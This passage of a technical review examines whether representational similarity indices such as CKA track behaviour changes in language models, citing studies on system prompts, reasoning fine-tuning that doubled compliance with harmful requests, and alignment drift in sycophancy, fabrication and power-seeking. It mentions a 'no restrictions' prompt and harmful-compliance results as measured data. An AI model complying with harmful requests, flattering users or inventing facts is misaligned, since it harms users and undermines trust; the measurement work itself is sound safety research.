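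The readout argument also relies on fitting new weights to each model, but a network's later layers already have their own weights, so two checkpoints can contain the same information and use it differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar when neither contains any information about the input that the other lacks. Even two checkpoints that met this standard at some layer could behave differently. For example, both might represent the same error in their working, but only one might go back and correct it.

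## Checking the indices against known differences in behaviour

An index returns a number for any two models, even if that number is unrelated to their behaviour. To validate an index, researchers apply it to models whose differences they already know and check whether its scores reflect them. Ding and colleagues did this for three indices, mostly on BERT. Later work covers more indices and larger models, but rarely models trained with reinforcement learning.

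### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark presented at ICLR 2025, tests 24 indices on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. It establishes known differences in two ways. In "grounding by prediction", the more two models' outputs differ, the less similar their representations should be. In "grounding by design", researchers train groups of models in deliberately different ways, and two models from the same group should score as more similar than two from different groups.

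| Test | What varies | What a good index should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Random seed | Score pairs with a larger accuracy gap as less similar |
| Output difference | Random seed | Score pairs with more different predictions as less similar |
| Label randomisation | Share of training labels that are random | Separate the groups |
| Shortcut affinity | How reliably a planted clue gives away the label | Separate the groups |
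| Augmentation | Amount of altered training data | Separate the groups |
| Layer order | Layer within one model | Score layers further apart as less similar |

The language models are BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned them to classify sentences from MNLI and from SST2, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment.

Linear CKA had the best median rank on language, but it came eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. No index was best on every test, even within one kind of data. The indices performed unevenly on BERT trained on SST2, for example.

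| Index | Accuracy difference | Output difference | Label randomisation | Shortcut affinity | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

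The first two columns and the last are rank correlations. The other three show how well the scores separate the groups, where 1 is perfect separation. Guessing would give about 0.17 with five groups of five models and 0.44 with two groups of five.

None of these five indices was good at predicting which BERT models differed in accuracy. Accuracy is a crude target because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different sentences. Most of the indices were better at predicting output difference, which compares the models' predicted probabilities sentence by sentence.

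Of the six tests, shortcut affinity comes closest to measuring whether two models reach their answers in different ways. CKA scored only 0.38 on it, while neighbour overlap scored 0.64. CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly for ResNet18, an image network, so the weakness isn't inherent in CKA's formula.

CKA's results also depend on the task. For SmolLM2, its correlation with output difference was 0.52 on SST2 but 0.08 on MNLI. Another index, which rotates one representation onto the other and then takes the cosine similarity of each input's two hidden states, reached 0.66 on MNLI. These correlations are uncertain because most of the sets contain ten models, which form 45 pairs that share models with one another.

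Klabunde and colleagues also computed Procrustes distance with and without first scaling each matrix to unit norm. On label randomisation with BERT and SST2, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. The overall size of the activations evidently helped to identify models that had memorised random labels, and CKA, like the scaled version, discards that information.

These results justify using CKA as one index for language models, but not as the only one. The benchmark covers classifiers rather than models that generate text, and it uses only the last hidden layer except in the layer-order test. Like the benchmark of Ding and colleagues, it compares only sibling models.

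### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Two models can score as similar because of patterns in the data. Almost identical sentences have similar hidden states in nearly any network, so the Gram matrices of different networks partly reflect the same pattern in the text. Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), treat this pattern as a confounder and subtract it.

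Let K be the Gram matrix of a layer's hidden states and K₀ the Gram matrix of the inputs themselves. The corrected matrix is

dK = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

This is a linear regression on the entries of the two tables, and α is the coefficient that leaves the smallest remainder. The subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so Cui and colleagues set these to zero, rescale the result, and compute CKA on the two corrected matrices.

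In their demonstration, they made two ruined copies of an image network by separately adding random noise to all the weights of each. CKA between the first layers of the ruined copies was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the working network and a fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the ruined pair and 0.72 for the working pair. The demonstration used only 20 images, so the small-sample bias of ordinary CKA may also have contributed to the 0.99.

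The correction helps most when a comparison spans several kinds of data. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each version with the original on text in its own language. English made up the largest part of the original training data, so they expected versions tuned on languages closer to English to stay more similar to the original. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.231 before the correction and 0.717 after it. But with only four languages, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

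The correction improved the prediction of behaviour much less. Across 50 image classifiers, the correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 0.139 to 0.145. Cui and colleagues also expect corrected and ordinary CKA to lead to similar conclusions when all the data come from one domain.

For two checkpoints of one run, we can estimate how much the correction could change. Suppose the text's own pattern accounts for a share s of the squared size of each Gram matrix, and let c be the CKA between the remainders. Ignoring the eigenvalue step,

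CKA = s + (1 − s)c

If s is 0.9, the correction reduces 0.9993, PRISM's lowest score after reinforcement learning, to 0.993. The gap from 1 is ten times as large but still small. The correction might be more useful for PRISM's finding that reinforcement learning lowered CKA more on mathematics than on Wikipedia, because s may differ between the two sources. The correction can't remove the similarity that results from starting training with the base model's weights.

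### System prompts and changes in output

CKA tracks behaviour in some language-model experiments. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, tested 20 system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a conversation. They gave 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same 100 queries with and without each prompt. The weights stayed the same, so any change in the hidden states came from the prompt.

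Penetration depth here is the share of layers where average CKA with the no-prompt condition falls below 0.95. Averaged over 14 of the models, it was 50% for prompts that assign a persona, 45% for formatting instructions and 5% for minimal prompts such as "You are an AI." This is roughly the order one would expect from how much each type of prompt changes an answer.

Models with greater penetration depth varied their answers more from prompt to prompt, with a Spearman correlation of 0.761 across the 17 models. The correlation was still 0.645 without the formatting prompts, which change the wording of an answer almost automatically. Output change was measured by how few word sequences the answers shared, so a paraphrase counts as a change. Each model contributes only one point, so the correlation doesn't show that CKA could rank different prompts within a single model.

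Usama and Chang tested whether the affected layers matter by replacing hidden states from a run with a system prompt with those from a run without one. They did this first at the five layers with the lowest CKA, then at the five with the highest. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the low-CKA layers' states had the larger effect on how much of the output was code. This is partly expected from the design of the test, because replacing a hidden state with a nearly identical one can't change the output much. The result shows that large changes in hidden states affect the output, but not whether small ones do.

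CKA and Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.992 in this study. System prompts seem to produce changes that differ mainly in size, and both indices respond to the size of a change. The indices can still disagree elsewhere, as they do when training replaces many low-variance directions.

The drops in CKA in affected layers, 0.05 to 0.40, were also far larger than PRISM's largest drop after RLVR, which was 0.0007. All three PRISM models would therefore have a penetration depth of zero, even though they improved on MATH-500.

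The underlying changes differ less than these drops suggest, because 1 − CKA grows with the square of a small change (proved in the same paper). PRISM's largest drop is about 70 times smaller than 0.05, but the underlying change may be only about eight times smaller.

Usama and Chang report a noise floor, which PRISM lacks. They compared halves of the data under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the 0.95 threshold is about 300 standard deviations below this average, but by their own figures it is about 16. That is still strict enough for large effects. However, the average falls 0.003 short of a perfect score, which is more than four times PRISM's largest drop, so this protocol would probably miss a drop as small as PRISM's.

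CKA can also give nearly the same results for opposite instructions. Prompts telling a model to refuse harmful requests had a penetration depth of only 7%, and a prompt telling it that it had no restrictions produced almost the same CKA curve across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997 between the two curves. The curves measure only how much each layer changed, and two changes of equal size can point in opposite directions, so this similarity does not establish Usama and Chang's conclusion that opposite instructions engage the same internal pathways. A simple classifier trained on the changes in hidden states identified the category of prompt with at least 85% accuracy at every layer, even where CKA stayed near 1.

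The queries may also have hidden the effect of the safety prompts. They covered general tasks such as factual recall and creative writing, which rarely call for refusal. An instruction to refuse violent requests may hardly alter the hidden states unless the query is such a request.

### Text chosen to elicit the behaviour

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and code, with no harmful content. Compliance rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. The training was SFT, so the results don't show whether RLVR would have the same effect.

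To find the layers involved, they ran 300 harmful requests and 300 ordinary instructions through each model before and after training, and took the hidden state at the last token of each. They then computed

r = (1 − CKA on harmful requests) / (1 − CKA on ordinary instructions)

A ratio above 1 means training changed the representation of harmful requests more. In the smaller model, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26. But it was also between 1.20 and 2.21 in layers 2 to 11, where Zhu and colleagues dismiss those values as noise because both distances are tiny.

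| Layer of the 3B model | 1 − CKA, harmful requests | 1 − CKA, ordinary instructions | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 | 0.013 |
| 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 | 0.101 |

The ratios are nearly equal, but the difference between the two distances is about eight times as large at layer 23. When both distances are close to zero, a small error in either can change the ratio a lot. PRISM's sevenfold ratio between mathematics and Wikipedia is well above any ratio in this study, although both distances are below 0.001. Reporting the two distances and their difference alongside the ratio avoids this problem.

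The ratio can also exceed 1 because the two sets of text differ. Ordinary CKA shrinks both distances when there are few inputs, and it shrinks them more when the hidden states vary in more directions. Suppose the participation ratio is 25 for the harmful requests and 75 for the more varied ordinary instructions. With 300 inputs of each kind, equal true distances would give a ratio of 1.15. Debiasing would correct this small-sample effect. But the harmful requests may also vary less, which would inflate their distance even after debiasing, as may happen with PRISM's mathematics texts. Harmless requests matched to the harmful ones in topic and style would make a better comparison.

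There is some evidence that the ratio identifies relevant layers. Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along a "safety direction", the average difference between the model's hidden states when refusing and when complying. In the 7B model, penalising only layers 15 to 19, where the ratio peaked, reduced compliance with harmful requests to 11.3%. Adding four more layers, three of them with ratios below 1, raised it to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 had little effect, leaving compliance at 18.7%. It returned to 10.0% only after they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32.

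A stronger check would compute the ratio for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 4B, which did not comply with harmful requests more often after similar training. If their ratios also peak above 1, the peak is not specific to models that became less safe.

Movement along the safety direction also tracked behaviour on individual prompts, which a single CKA score computed over 300 prompts can't do. Among the roughly 100 requests whose harmfulness score changed, larger movement away from refusal correlated with a larger rise in harmfulness (rank correlation 0.475 for the smaller model and 0.277 for the larger one).

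### Alignment drift after SFT and RLVR

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of SFT and RLVR on behaviour that neither was meant to change. They trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and on programming, then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to accept correction.

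| Across 60 combinations of model and aspect | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly changed | 18 | 3 |
| Statistically equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

All three clear changes after RLVR were in Llama-3.1-8B. It resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed stereotypes less, but it made up facts more often. RLVR can therefore change behaviour well outside the training task, though it usually didn't in these runs.

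The comparison doesn't isolate the training method. SFT used a learning rate two to four times as high and took about twice as many steps, and only the RLVR runs included a small penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. When Elcock and colleagues added a strong version of this penalty to SFT in two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one run, so the study can't show how much the results vary by chance.

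For the internal measurements, they used directions for specific concepts instead of CKA. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal, they collected matched examples with and without the behaviour and averaged each group's hidden states at one layer. They then divided the distance between the two averages after training by the distance before it. A ratio below 1 means that the model separates the two groups less after training. SFT lowered this ratio for several concepts, while RLVR left it close to 1.

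Across the trained checkpoints, changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with absolute correlations from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. This is better evidence of a link to specific behaviour than any CKA result above. However, some correlations were positive and others negative, with no rule for predicting which, so a shift in separation can indicate that a behaviour has changed but not whether it has become more or less common.

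Pooling the training methods may also make the measure look more sensitive than it is. If the RLVR checkpoints all show little change on either axis, the SFT checkpoints produce most of the correlation. Testing whether the measure can distinguish between RLVR models would require correlations within the RLVR group alone.

Representational distance also did not track some behaviours during SFT. Sycophancy, for example, changed early and then partly recovered, while the representations kept moving further from those of the original model.

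### A proposed test for base and RLVR pairs

None of these studies establishes what a CKA of 0.999 between a starting checkpoint and its RLVR successor can rule out. To find out, the test proposed below combines repeated runs, a planted behaviour, text that elicits that behaviour, and a local measure reported beside 1 − CKA.

**Repeated runs.** Researchers would train the same starting checkpoint with RLVR about five times, changing only the random seed. Each trained model would differ from the start partly through changes that all the runs share and partly through changes peculiar to its own run. Two sibling models differ only through the second kind, and each contributes its own. For small, independent changes, 1 − CKA behaves like a squared distance, so

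shared change ≈ (distance from start to trained model) − ½ × (distance between siblings)

Suppose a checkpoint's distance from the start is 0.0007. If sibling checkpoints are 0.0002 apart, the shared change is about 0.0006, so nearly all of the movement is repeatable. If they are 0.0012 apart, the shared change is only about 0.0001. The spread of these estimates across the runs gives the noise floor.

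To plant a known behaviour, a second set of five runs would use the same data and settings, plus a small reward for a harmless habit that a program can check, such as writing "Check:" before the final answer whenever a problem mentions money. The average distance between models with and without the habit, minus the average distance between siblings, estimates the change due to the habit. Saving checkpoints when the habit appears in 10%, 50% and 90% of the relevant answers would show how common it must be before each index detects it.

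Researchers would run all the models on three sets of text: problems about money, the same problems rewritten without money, and general web text. An index with good specificity should detect the habit of writing "Check:" mainly in the first set. The texts should include solutions written by both the starting checkpoint and the trained models, since scores can depend on which model wrote the text. Researchers should also compute separate scores for the tokens just before the final answer, where "Check:" would appear.

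The results would include debiased 1 − CKA to at least six decimal places, computed with and without the largest channels, alongside neighbour overlap on the same tokens. Comparing next-token probabilities at those positions would confirm that the models behave differently there.

| Planted habit | Ordinary RLVR run | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Change detected | Training made a repeatable change, and the targeted texts can help to locate it |
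| Detected | No change detected | Evidence against a change as large as the habit's on that text |
| Not detected | Change detected | The run changed the hidden states more than the habit did, but the importance of the change is unknown |
| Not detected | No change detected | No conclusion, because the index missed a change known to exist |

A habit tied to one word is much simpler than a new way of solving problems, so an index that detects the habit may not detect the new method. Researchers could plant several behaviours, including one with no fixed wording, such as trying a small example before attempting a proof. The ten or more training runs would be affordable for a model of one or two billion parameters but expensive for a large one, and a detection limit measured on a small model may not apply to a large one.
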